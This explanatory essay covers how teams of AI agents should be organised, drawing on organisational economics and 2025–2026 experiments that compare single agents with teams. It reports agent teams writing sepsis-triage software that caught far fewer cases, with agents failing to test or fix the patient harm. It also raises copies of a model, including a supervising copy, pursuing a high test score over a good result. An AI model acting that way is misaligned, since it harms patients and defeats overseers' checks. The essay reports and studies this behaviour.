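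### Scarce expertise

Managers often know things that their subordinates don't. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains hierarchies by the effort it takes to acquire and find knowledge. Teaching every worker to solve rare problems would be wasteful, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to specialists.

Suppose that workers can solve a share F of their problems and take the rest to a specialist, who spends h times as long helping with each one as a worker spends on a problem. One specialist can then support 1/(h(1 − F)) workers. If h is 0.2, a specialist can support 50 workers who solve 90% of their problems, or 100 who solve 95%.

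Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated that this kind of organisation raises the output of American law offices by at least 30%. They call the effect substantial but not dramatic, because lawyers' problems are diverse and tend to need customised solutions. Research problems are at least as diverse.

Copies of one model all start with the same knowledge, so an agent that lacks the knowledge to solve a problem gains little by asking another copy. A developer also has to teach the model a rare skill only once, however many copies will use it. A hierarchy of knowledge still makes sense if the specialists are people, or if some models are much more capable and more expensive than others. In the second case, a laboratory could let cheap agents do routine work and pass the difficult parts to a few expensive ones.

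### Specialisation

Workers don't need different talents to benefit from specialising. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published in 1992), all workers start out identical, and they specialise because learning a task is more useful to someone who will perform it often. Becker and Murphy argue that the cost of coordinating specialists limits specialisation more often than the size of the market, which was Adam Smith's explanation. For example, historians who each studied only a few years could learn more about each year, but they would constantly have to consult those who studied the years before and after.

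In their model, each member's net output is the gain from specialisation minus the output lost to coordination, and both grow with team size n. For example, if the gain is 10√n and the loss is n − 1, net output per member is highest in a team of 25, at 26 units, compared with 10 for someone working alone. If the loss from coordination halves, the best team size rises to 100.

The benefit comes entirely from time spent on learning. If every worker already had every skill, output per member would not rise with team size, and Becker and Murphy point out that teams of one would then be best. Copies of a highly capable AI model come close to this case, so Becker and Murphy's analysis suggests giving each agent a whole problem. But it measures output per worker and doesn't consider how soon the work is finished. A laboratory that needed results quickly would still put many agents on one problem.

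Agents also learn things during a project that other copies don't know. An agent that has just read a large part of a program can change it without reading it again, so it makes sense to keep assigning that agent to the same part, even though any other copy could learn to do the work. In 2025 Epoch AI observed that developers often gave agents fixed roles, such as searching for sources or checking citations. It expected these roles to disappear as companies trained models to divide up the work themselves.

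### Incentives and monitoring

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that firms need supervisors because teams make individual effort hard to see. If two people lift heavy boxes into a truck together, nobody can tell from the number of boxes how hard each person lifted. Either can work less hard and leave more of the work to the other. The team may therefore benefit from paying someone to watch. Alchian and Demsetz argued that this person will watch carefully if he keeps whatever is left after paying the others.

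The temptation to shirk grows with the size of the team. If ten members share their income equally, someone whose extra effort earns the team $100 receives only $10 of it. With 100 members, they receive $1. Becker and Murphy add that in a larger team, more people can hold up the others by threatening to withhold work that everyone needs. They think families can divide labour extensively because people who care about each other are less likely to shirk or make such threats.

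AI agents do not work for wages or promotions, and a laboratory can record every message they write and every command they run, so it can find out which agent did what. This removes much of the original reason for supervisors, although somebody still has to read the records. But agents can have faulty aims without being selfish. If training has taught a model to pursue a high test score instead of a good result, all its copies may do the same, including one that supervises the rest.

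### What agents forget and overlook

Some problems that managers deal with are worse for AI. A human researcher can remember a project for years, while an agent can only work with the text in its context window. When the window is full, the agent has to continue from a summary or hand over to a new copy. If nobody wrote down why the team rejected an approach, a later agent may try it again. A laboratory therefore needs better records for agents than for people, or a lead that keeps track of the state of the project, although the lead's context window is limited too.

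Copies of an AI model also tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of missing an error. If three reviewers work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If they are copies that miss exactly the same errors, the chance is still 20%. Human managers can ask someone with a different background to check the work. A laboratory of AI agents could use models from several developers, or tests that do not depend on a model's judgement.

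### Leaving the checking to others

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each can assume somebody else will act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents, which had no pay to protect and no reason to compete.

In the main experiment, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager divided it among eight coders, who could not message each other. All nine agents used the same Claude model. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No software could meet both targets, so the agents had to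 decide how much safety to give up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would have cost at least $1,445 per patient.

With all five models, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and one to five points for the other two. In a second task, the agents built a system for recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A laboratory therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the ability of its members, or from how the same team behaved on another task.

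Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the agents' transcripts. In teams, agents were less likely to test the complete sepsis program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did notice. Many stayed within their assigned part of the work. This is reasonable for each agent, since rewriting others' work without permission can also cause harm, but it left nobody in charge of the result.

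They also tried several ways of organising the team. The table shows how much some of these raised the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged across the models, and how much of each gain they could attribute statistically to more testing, noticing and fixing.

| Change from the basic team | Gain in percentage points | Share of gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| A group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
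| A safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| A safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| A safety lead and a safety document | 31.8 | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager also wrote the safety document, which set out the safety requirements, before dividing the work. The document did not make agents test more, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable arrangement in both software tasks. The gain from the group chat was indistinguishable from chance.

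Giving one agent both the duty and the authority to deal with the whole program helped, and it adds very little management. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. A human organisation might also give one person this duty and authority, although the agents' problem did not come from laziness or self-interest.

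The evidence is weaker for the recommendation task, where differences in testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic. The experiments measured how teams balanced two conflicting goals, where a team that catches fewer sepsis cases also spends less, so they do not show that teams do worse research. Still, research has the same weakness if each agent checks its own part and nobody checks whether the parts support the conclusion. A safety lead can run a program that eight coders wrote, but a single agent could not check everything that 10,000 agents produce.

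### People at the top

As of December 2026, people still direct much of the work at AI companies. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figures measure different things, and Anthropic's relies on ratings by its own models, but both imply that people were still closely involved in most of the work.

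People and AI agents tend to divide work by type of decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

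This resembles Garicano's hierarchy, with people as the specialists. Suppose that 88% of code changes need ten minutes of a person's time. In an eight-hour day, 100 people could handle 4,800 of these, which limits the total to about 5,500 changes, however many agents there are. If only 1% of changes needed a person, the same 100 people could support 480,000 changes a day. The benefit of a very large AI workforce therefore depends heavily on how often agents need help.

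Anthropic has described a future in which AI automates much of its own development while people still set the direction. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, companies with 100 people could then do the work of organisations with 100,000. Each person would have to direct as much work as 1,000 people do today.

In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) models what happens when this kind of direction stays scarce. A laboratory has one leader, whose judgement and attention are fixed, and needs workers to carry out projects. As AI gradually takes over the workers' tasks, projects become cheaper and the laboratory does more of them, but each needs fewer people. The number of human workers can therefore rise at first and then fall.

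The table applies his model to a field in which AI can eventually do every task except the leader's. As in his main example, AI costs a tenth as much as a person per task, and output is proportional to the amount of work raised to the power of 0.6. All figures are relative to a laboratory without AI.

| Workers' tasks that AI does | Amount of work | Output | Human workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
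| 50% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 64 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 99% | 255 | 28 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 316 | 32 | 0 |

When AI does everything except leading, the laboratory does 316 times as much work but produces only 32 times as much output, because the leader has to divide their attention among many more projects. The number of human workers peaks when AI does about 93% of their tasks.

Fourie expects this peak around 2028 in fields where AI can do nearly all the workers' tasks, such as algebra and theoretical computer science. The date depends on many assumptions, including that researchers will use AI for almost everything it can do. He found no detectable effect of AI on team size among 2,279 lead researchers through 2025, but few researchers were using AI agents by then, so this is not strong evidence against the model.

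His model also assumes that AI never replaces the leader. If agents could choose good problems and judge the results, human attention would no longer limit the laboratory. Until then, the laboratory will need people with good judgement. Fourie warns that such people may be harder to find if researchers acquire that judgement by doing the work that AI takes over.

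## Controlled tests of AI teams against single agents

AI agents can do without some of the management that people need, but they have their own weaknesses, so we can't tell from theory alone how well they work together. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams. Most of the teams were small, and the results vary greatly by task.

### Five ways to organise agents

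*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five common structures. A single agent does the whole task itself. Independent agents work on the task without communicating, and a program joins their answers. In peer discussion, agents read each other's answers over several rounds and try to agree. In a team with a lead agent, the lead divides the task, checks the results and combines them. A hybrid team also has a lead, but its workers can message each other.

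The table shows how the number of messages grows with the number of workers, n, and the number of rounds, r.

| Structure | Messages | 3 workers, 3 rounds | 100 workers, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 0 | 0 |
| Independent agents | n final answers | 3 | 100 |
| Peer discussion | rn messages, each read by n − 1 others | 9 messages, 18 readings | 300 messages, 29,700 readings |
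| Lead agent | rn exchanges with the lead | 9 | 300 |
| Hybrid | rn exchanges with the lead, plus messages between workers | More than 9 | More than 300 |

A lead agent saves little in a very small team. In the experiments, a single agent took about seven turns to finish a task, where a turn is one step of reasoning and response. Teams of independent agents took 11 turns in total, teams that discussed as peers took 26, teams with a lead took 28, and hybrid teams took 44. A curve fitted to averages like these implies that doubling a team's size would roughly triple its turns.

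### 260 comparisons

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Each combination of model, structure and benchmark is one configuration. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

Most teams had three workers. Every structure had the same tools and instructions, and about the same reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, so a team of three had to share what a single agent had to itself. The budget does not seem to have covered all token use, though, because teams with a lead used about three times as many tokens per success as single agents.

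The table gives the average results. The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, so +81% means the rate rose from 35% to 63%.

| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing company finances | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Running a computer with typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
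| Fixing faults in software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Office work such as email and scheduling | 63% | −11% | −1% |

The largest gain, 80.8%, was in financial analysis. A lead could ask one agent to read news and regulations, another to read official filings, and another to assess a company's operations. Each could start without the others' findings.

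The largest loss, 70.0%, was in Minecraft. A single agent can make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. One team with a lead agent assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was needed. A team makes little sense for this task, but the result shows how much performance can fall when agents divide work whose steps depend on each other.

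Across all the benchmarks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. This average is not very useful because it combines large gains and large losses.

Some central checking seems to help. Teams with a lead did better than independent agents on five of the six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues also estimated that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not of the increase in wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, only 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed on 53%. Teams with a lead failed about as often as single agents. The comparison also puts independent agents at a disadvantage, because the program joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.

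More coordination did not bring further gains. Hybrid teams took 60% more turns than teams with a lead and succeeded slightly less often, though the difference in success was not statistically significant.

In a small test of web searches, teams with a weak lead and strong workers did slightly better than teams with a strong lead and cheaper, weaker workers, an arrangement a laboratory might expect to save money. This held for all three companies' models, with differences of two to five percentage points. Most of the mixed teams with a lead did much worse than teams that used the strong model throughout.

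### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This makes sense, because a team then has fewer failures to correct but still has to coordinate. If the finding holds, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve, and laboratories should save them for tasks that a single agent usually fails.

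The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker than it first appears. The threshold comes from an equation that predicts success from features of the model, the team and the task. One term represents how the effect of adding agents changes as single agents get better, and it is no longer statistically significant after allowing for the similarity of results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The tendency of teams to do better on tasks that single agents do well remains significant, but this is to be expected. Office work is also an exception to the threshold, since peer discussion improved on a single agent's success rate of 63% by 5.6%.

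Other results do support the threshold, which correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark for fixing software or operating a computer. Newer models also fit the pattern on web searches. GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from 34% to 48%.

The full equation accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out when fitting it (R² = 0.373). A simpler equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so measuring messages, overlapping work and errors improves the predictions very little.

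The equation is better at ranking the structures than at predicting success rates. It picked the best of the five structures for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models, it wrongly predicted for each one that hybrid teams would do best. The equation may help developers choose a structure for a familiar kind of task, but it cannot predict how thousands of agents would do on a new research problem.

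### When each agent has part of the data

A team may fail because its members communicate badly or because the problem is too hard for the model. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *SILO-BENCH* to separate these two causes. They divided the data for 30 computing problems equally among teams of 2 to 100 agents, who had to exchange information until every agent could submit the correct answer. A single agent running on the same model received all the data and answered alone. Both attempted the same problems, so the difference between their results measures what was lost by dividing the data.

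The problems had three levels of communication difficulty. In the easiest, such as finding the largest number, each agent can send one result to a collector. In the next, such as calculating running totals, agents mainly need results from their neighbours. In the hardest, such as sorting a long list, any agent may need data from any other.

The table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each cell gives the single agent's rate, then the team's, then the share of the single agent's performance that the team lost.

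| Team size | One collector | Neighbours | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% → 82% (15% lost) | 90% → 62% (31%) | 80% → 41% (49%) |
| 10 | 77% → 51% (33%) | 73% → 22% (70%) | 60% → 9% (85%) |
| 50 | 33% → 18% (46%) | 30% → 6% (80%) | 27% → 0% (100%) |
| 100 | 20% → 10% (50%) | 13% → 5% (62%) | 10% → 0% (100%) |

Even teams of two agents performed 15% to 49% worse than a single agent. Teams of 50 performed 80% to 100% worse on the two harder levels. The single agent also did worse when compared with larger teams, because those teams had more data in total. In the comparison with 100 agents, it was rarely right either, so the percentages for that team size compare two poor results.

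The agents often chose a sensible way to communicate. When they had to find the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which became the collector without being assigned the role. But they had trouble deciding when they had enough information and combining it correctly. In one team of 100, an agent answered after hearing from only 28 others. Another team of 100 submitted 12 different answers. On the hardest problems, having an unofficial leader made things worse, because the leader received more data than it could process.

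This test is stricter than most research. A laboratory can usually copy its data to every agent, and it needs only one correct answer that it can recognise, not 100. Still, agents on a long project learn different things as they work, and they face a similar problem in combining what they know. Liu and colleagues used only three open models and did not test teams with an assigned lead.

### Teams that write software

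Software gives agents a clearer way to combine their work, because tests can show whether the finished program runs. In CooperBench (2026), a benchmark of more than 600 programming tasks from Stanford researchers and their colleagues, two agents each had to add a different feature to the same real program, and their code could conflict. On average, pairs still had a success rate about 30% lower than a single agent that built both features. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke promises about what they would change, and misjudged what their partners were doing.

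Assigning subtasks in advance prevents some of this. In the experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, teams that chose their own subtasks had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks. Agents in the self-organised teams overwrote one another's files and sometimes started subtasks that depended on code another agent hadn't finished.

With fixed assignments, a fast agent could not take over work from a slow one. The slowest agent in each round typically finished 2.6 seconds later than the average when tasks were assigned, and 1.4 seconds later when agents chose their own. On the highly serial tasks, teams with assigned subtasks used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but finished only 1.13 times as fast.

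In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for an optimal team size by having teams of up to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. For nearly all the applications, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

This does not mean that eight agents are the most productive. Suppose a project needs 64,000 tokens for planning, plus 10,000 for each agent's work, plus 1,000 × n² for coordination among n agents. One agent would use 75,000 tokens. Eight agents would use 26,000 each, the lowest figure for any team size, but 208,000 in total. Token use per agent falls at first only because the planning tokens are divided among more agents. In the real experiment, too, total token use kept rising with team size. Wu and colleagues did not measure how team size affected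 the speed of the work or the quality of the applications, so their study gives no reason to prefer eight agents to one.

They also tested a team with a coordinator and specialists, inspired by Brooks's comparison of a programming team to a surgical team. On five applications, the team completed an average of 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Anthropic's Claude Code working alone. The team used about as many tokens but took a third longer. The gain is small for a test of only five applications, and most of it came from two of them.

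### Sixty-four searchers

Much larger teams can work well if their members rarely need to communicate. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, built a system in which one lead agent directs many web searchers that never communicate with each other. Each searcher receives a question, looks for evidence and reports back. The lead records the evidence in a graph that links each claim to the sources supporting or contradicting it. The lead then looks for gaps and conflicts, sends out more searchers to resolve them, and answers using only the graph.

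On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are very hard to find online, a single searcher answered 55.0% correctly. Argus answered 74.5% with eight initial searchers and 86.2% with 64. The failure rate fell from 45% to 25.5% and then to 13.8%, nearly halving with each eightfold increase in searchers.

The lead did not become a bottleneck, even though the 64 searchers used 25.6 million tokens per question. Its summary of the evidence was about 21,500 tokens long, roughly 1,200 times shorter. However, running 64 searchers takes 64 times as many tokens as running one.

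But extra computing power alone does not explain the improvement. When eight searchers worked independently and took a majority vote, they answered only 56.2% of questions correctly. When another model combined their findings instead, the score was 56.5%. The searchers often found the same evidence, and the lead's follow-up questions sent them to look for what was still missing.

This is light management, with one lead, a shared record and no messages between workers. It suits web searches because any worker may find the missing fact, and others can check it without repeating the whole search. A problem would be much harder to manage this way if each discovery changed what everyone else should do.

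### A rule for working in parallel

Most projects contain some work that is easy to divide and some that is not. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, therefore developed a system that makes a separate decision at each stage. A lead agent lists the subtasks and which ones depend on others. It groups subtasks that could run at the same time into a layer, and then compares two costs:

serial cost = the sum of the costs of all subtasks

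parallel cost = the cost of the longest subtask + the cost of rediscovering context + the cost of making the results consistent

SquidAgent starts each worker as a copy of the lead's session, with everything the lead has already read and decided, so workers spend almost no effort rediscovering context. A human manager can't copy their knowledge this way. Before the workers start, the lead also writes down shared conventions, such as names and formats, which replaces the work of reconciling their results.

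The lead makes these estimates in output tokens instead of minutes, because models are bad at predicting how long their own work will take. Across 59 subtasks, predicted and actual values had a correlation of 0.77 for tokens but only 0.16 for time. To allow for errors, SquidAgent works in parallel only if the serial estimate is more than 1.9 times the parallel estimate.

The table applies this rule to an invented textbook. The six chapters are mostly separate, while the four appendices refer to each other.

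| | Six chapters | Four appendices |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for each part | 5,000 for one, 4,000 for each of the others | 2,000, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 |
| Serial cost | 25,000 | 9,500 |
| Longest part | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Shared conventions | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Parallel cost | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Serial cost ÷ parallel cost | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Decision | Parallel | Serial |

Working in parallel on the chapters saves time but not tokens, since the agents write 27,000 tokens in total instead of 25,000.

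Lin and colleagues found a real case like this when SquidAgent wrote a mathematics reference book. With a safety margin of 1.8 or less, it wrote the four appendices in parallel and produced 34 to 41 words per second over the whole book. With a margin of 2.0 or more, it wrote them one after another and produced 45 to 51 words per second. The predictions had favoured parallel work by nearly two to one, so the lead must have badly underestimated the overhead of coordination. Lin and colleagues chose the standard margin of 1.9 based on this book, which was also one of the nine projects in their main evaluation.

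Across those nine projects, SquidAgent averaged 38.1 words per second, compared with 17.2 for Claude Code alone. It met 98.2% of the quality requirements, while Claude Code met 97.1%. In a test on four of the projects, SquidAgent's speed fell by about a third when it worked in parallel wherever possible instead of comparing costs first.

The projects mostly involved writing code and text. Output tokens are a poor measure of time when agents have to wait for something, such as a training run or a chemical reaction. A research laboratory could use the same comparison if it included the waiting time in each subtask.

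### How far the results reach

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets to test which made better use of a fixed amount of computing power. Their tests do not show whether a laboratory with plenty of computing power could get better results by adding agents, because a team with three times the budget might do better even if it wasted half of it. Testing that would require comparing the team with a single agent that has as much time and computing power as it can use.

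The tasks were also short. A budget of 4,800 tokens is only a few pages of text, so a single agent could easily keep the whole task in its context window. It would lose this advantage on a project that ran for days, such as the machine-learning research some agents now do.

Newer models are more capable than those used in the main experiments, but it is unclear whether this favours teams. Better models may send clearer messages and combine results more reliably, but they can also do more alone. The sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues also showed that capable models can still work poorly together.

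Hardly any of these tasks required a discovery. The agents mostly looked for existing facts, solved problems with known answers or built familiar kinds of software. Financial analysis and web searches resemble the evidence-gathering part of research, and teams did well at both under the right conditions. None of the tests shows how well a team can choose a research question or change its plan after a surprising result.

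Most of the models had no special training for teamwork, and the Argus results suggest that such training can help. Zhang and colleagues trained the lead with a reward for correct answers and a bonus when its follow-up searches improved the answer. They trained it with only one kind of searcher, but it also worked with others. With eight initial searchers, the lead raised accuracy from 64.0% to 78.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 70.2% to 82.4% for Seed-2.0-Pro, a model from ByteDance. The lead was a fairly small model and, on its own, a weaker searcher than either of the models it directed.

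## AI research agents that share a record of experiments

The tests in the previous section were short, but an agent doing machine-learning research can run experiments for days, and each result changes what is worth trying next. In 2026, several groups built systems where these agents coordinate mostly through a shared record of what they have tried.

Much of this work builds on autoresearch, a small program that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. A single agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one H100 chip, and checks the score. The agent keeps the change if the score has improved and discards it otherwise. It then tries another change, and continues until someone stops it. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen, so lower is better. Karpathy's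 original script scores 0.998.

Shortly before this, Karpathy had tried similar research with eight agents, each with its own chip. He ran them as eight independent researchers and also under a "chief scientist" agent that assigned work to the others. Neither arrangement worked well. The agents were good at carrying out clearly described ideas, but their own ideas were poor and their experiments careless. One agent concluded that a larger network scores better, without allowing for the extra time it takes to train. Karpathy still thought that autoresearch should imitate a "research community" of doctoral students instead of a single student.

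### How AutoScientists works

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, describe a system that comes close to this. It normally has nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three are analysts, which propose experiments, and six are experiment agents, which run them. No agent is in charge. They all read and write a shared record with five parts:

- the best program so far, with everything needed to reproduce it
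- a log of every experiment, including failures
- a register of dead ends for each team
- a forum for proposals, criticism and results
- a queue of planned experiments for each team.

A run begins without any teams. The agents read the task, post possible research directions on the forum, criticise each other's suggestions and vote on whether to keep talking. Once a majority votes to stop, the participating analyst whose name comes last alphabetically turns the discussion into a roster that gives each team a direction and members. Choosing the analyst by name avoids an argument about who does this. In the language-model task, the agents formed one team for the model's architecture, one for the training schedule and one for the optimiser, the method that adjusts the model's weights.

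The analysts then fill the queues. Each time an analyst runs, it looks for settings that nobody has changed yet, calculates how much similar changes have helped, and proposes two experiments. The two experiments must explore different directions, and normally at least one must be bold, for example by changing the size of the model by 10% or more. An analyst that proposes returning to a dead end must explain what would be different this time.

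An experiment agent claims an experiment from a shared queue before running it. The queue has a version number that changes with every edit, and the system rejects a claim based on an old version, so two agents cannot take the same experiment. The agent then applies the experiment's change to the best program so far, trains the model and records the result where every team can see it.

Scores vary by chance even when the program stays the same. An agent that mistakes a lucky run for an improvement misleads all the others, because they build on the same program. AutoScientists therefore estimates σ, the standard deviation of the score across runs of the same program. If a change improves the score by more than 2σ, it becomes part of the best program at once. If the improvement is smaller, the agent runs the program again with different random numbers, and the change is accepted only if both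 runs beat the old score.

This rule reduces false improvements but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose chance variation follows a bell curve and the old score was neither lucky nor unlucky. A useless change then has a 2% chance of improving the score by more than 2σ, and a 48% chance of a smaller improvement, which the second run confirms half the time. About 26% of useless changes would therefore pass, compared with 50% if one better score were enough.

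When a team stops making progress, for example after ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion. They can then close a team, split it, merge it with another or start a new one.

### Fewer experiments for the same result

On the language-model task, AutoScientists reached a score of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while autoresearch needed 65. However, AutoScientists used more tokens than autoresearch, though fewer than ten times as many.

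After 50 experiments, AutoScientists had reached 0.9777 and autoresearch 0.9790, but this advantage did not last. A longer run of autoresearch ended at 0.9773 after 83 experiments, about level with AutoScientists at 0.9777 after 71. The advantage may also depend partly on luck, since one of two further runs of AutoScientists finished at 0.9795, worse than autoresearch's 0.9790.

Gao and colleagues then gave both systems the program that AutoScientists had found after 50 experiments, along with its list of dead ends. In 93 experiments, AutoScientists accepted seven more changes, one of them only a new measurement of the starting score, and reached 0.9730. Autoresearch found no improvement in 100 experiments. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values, and never proposed changing the order of two steps inside the model, the first change that helped AutoScientists.

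AutoScientists also did better than autoresearch on BioML-Bench, a set of 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks. On average, its solutions ranked above 74.4% of human submissions, compared with 66.1% for autoresearch. Most of the gain came from drug discovery, where AutoScientists averaged 64.5% and autoresearch 46.2%. Both systems averaged 97% on protein engineering.

Most of these comparisons rest on one run per task. One exception is the task of predicting how mutations in the coronavirus spike protein affect how strongly it binds to human cells, on which each system had three runs. Both systems started from the best existing method. The correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.838 for AutoScientists and 0.809 for autoresearch, and every AutoScientists run beat every autoresearch run. All three AutoScientists runs, but none of the autoresearch runs, found a useful way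 to rescale the data.

### Removing one part at a time

Gao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The biomedical tasks in the table are predicting whether a drug blocks a channel in heart cells, identifying which cells communicate with each other, and predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins in the blood. Higher scores are better for every task except language-model training, where lower scores are better.

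| Version | Language-model training | Heart channel | Cell communication | Blood proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.9777 | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.873 |
| No analysts | 0.9817 | 0.738 | 0.858 | 0.813 |
| No comments between agents | 0.9814 | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.714 |
| Teams fixed in advance | 0.9833 | 0.807 | 0.628 | 0.811 |
| Independent agents, no shared record | 0.9833 | 0.853 | 0.435 | 0.784 |

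In the independent version of the language-model training experiment, six experiment agents each had their own copy of the program and could not see the others' results. Five of the six made the same first discovery within their first two experiments, which was to halve the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. Gao and colleagues estimate that the agents spent about a third of their 50 experiments on duplicates. This duplication is one of the losses behind the parallelization penalty, and it was already large with six workers.

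The agents then went in different directions and produced programs that nobody could combine. The best program scored 0.9833 (lower is better), worse than the 0.9790 that a single autoresearch agent reached with the same number of experiments. Six agents sharing 50 experiments have only about eight each, so none could build a long chain of improvements. A shared record lets every agent start its next experiment from one agent's success.

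Agents that kept the shared files but could not comment on each other's work reached a score of 0.9814. Their teams still repeated some of each other's tests and needed about 1.85 times as many experiments as a comparable run of the full system to reach a similar score.

The benefit of sharing was less clear on the heart-channel task. The full system scored 0.867 in the run shown in the table but averaged 0.853 over three runs, the same as the independent agents' score. On the blood-protein task, the independent agents outscored agents that had the shared record but no comments. Each reduced version ran only once per task, so small differences are weak evidence.

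The evidence that teams need to reorganise during a run is also weak. When Gao and colleagues gave AutoScientists the same starting teams its agents had chosen and kept them fixed, it scored 0.9794 on language-model training, which is worse than the full system's 0.9777 but within the range of that system's three runs. Fixed teams that the agents had not chosen did much worse, at 0.9833, so choosing sensible teams at the start seems to matter more.

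### The organisation that remained

AutoScientists has no manager, but its designers built a lot of organisation into it. They fixed the number of agents and their two roles before each run. A monitor program wakes the agents in a fixed rotation, and one agent writes the roster after each discussion. Software keeps two agents from claiming the same experiment, and the analysts have written rules about what kinds of experiments to propose.

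AutoScientists handles several of a human research manager's jobs through shared procedures. Work is assigned through queues, failures are recorded in a register of dead ends, the 2σ rule is used to decide which results to trust, and agents move between teams through forum discussions. This is light management by most of the measures in the first section, with only two roles and no layers of hierarchy. However, Gao and colleagues do not report how much of the agents' effort went into discussion, or how that share changes as the team grows.

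Their tests of team size suggest that it could become a problem. On language-model training, where lower scores are better, teams of two, four and nine agents all reached about 0.978, but 14 agents did worse, reaching 0.982 in a similar number of experiments. On a version of the spike-protein task without a starting method, two agents did best and results got steadily worse as the team grew. The largest team was not the best on any of the three tasks.

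More agents can still save time. Gao and colleagues estimate that if all agents could work at once, nine would finish the language-model task in about 8 rounds, compared with 26 for two. In a direct measurement, running experiments on four chips instead of one made the work 2.2 times as fast. The gain was limited because more chips do not shorten the time agents spend thinking.

### Two agents, the same feature, twice

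A shared record shows what other agents have finished, but not necessarily what they are doing now. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, found a clear example in CORAL, a system whose agents choose their own experiments and share their results and notes. Four CORAL agents were rewriting libexpat, a program that reads XML files, in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions.

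Agent A had just raised the best score from 7.10 to 8.42, and agent B took A's version as its starting point. Both then decided to add the same check for duplicate names. A submitted first and scored 8.74. Two minutes later, B submitted nearly identical code and got the same score. B had looked at the shared log only at the start of its session, before A's 8.74 result was there.

Both agents noticed the duplication, then chose the same feature to work on next. This time B posted a note claiming it, but A had last checked the list of notes before then, so it built the feature too. Both versions scored 9.79. In 13 minutes, the two agents had each built the same two features.

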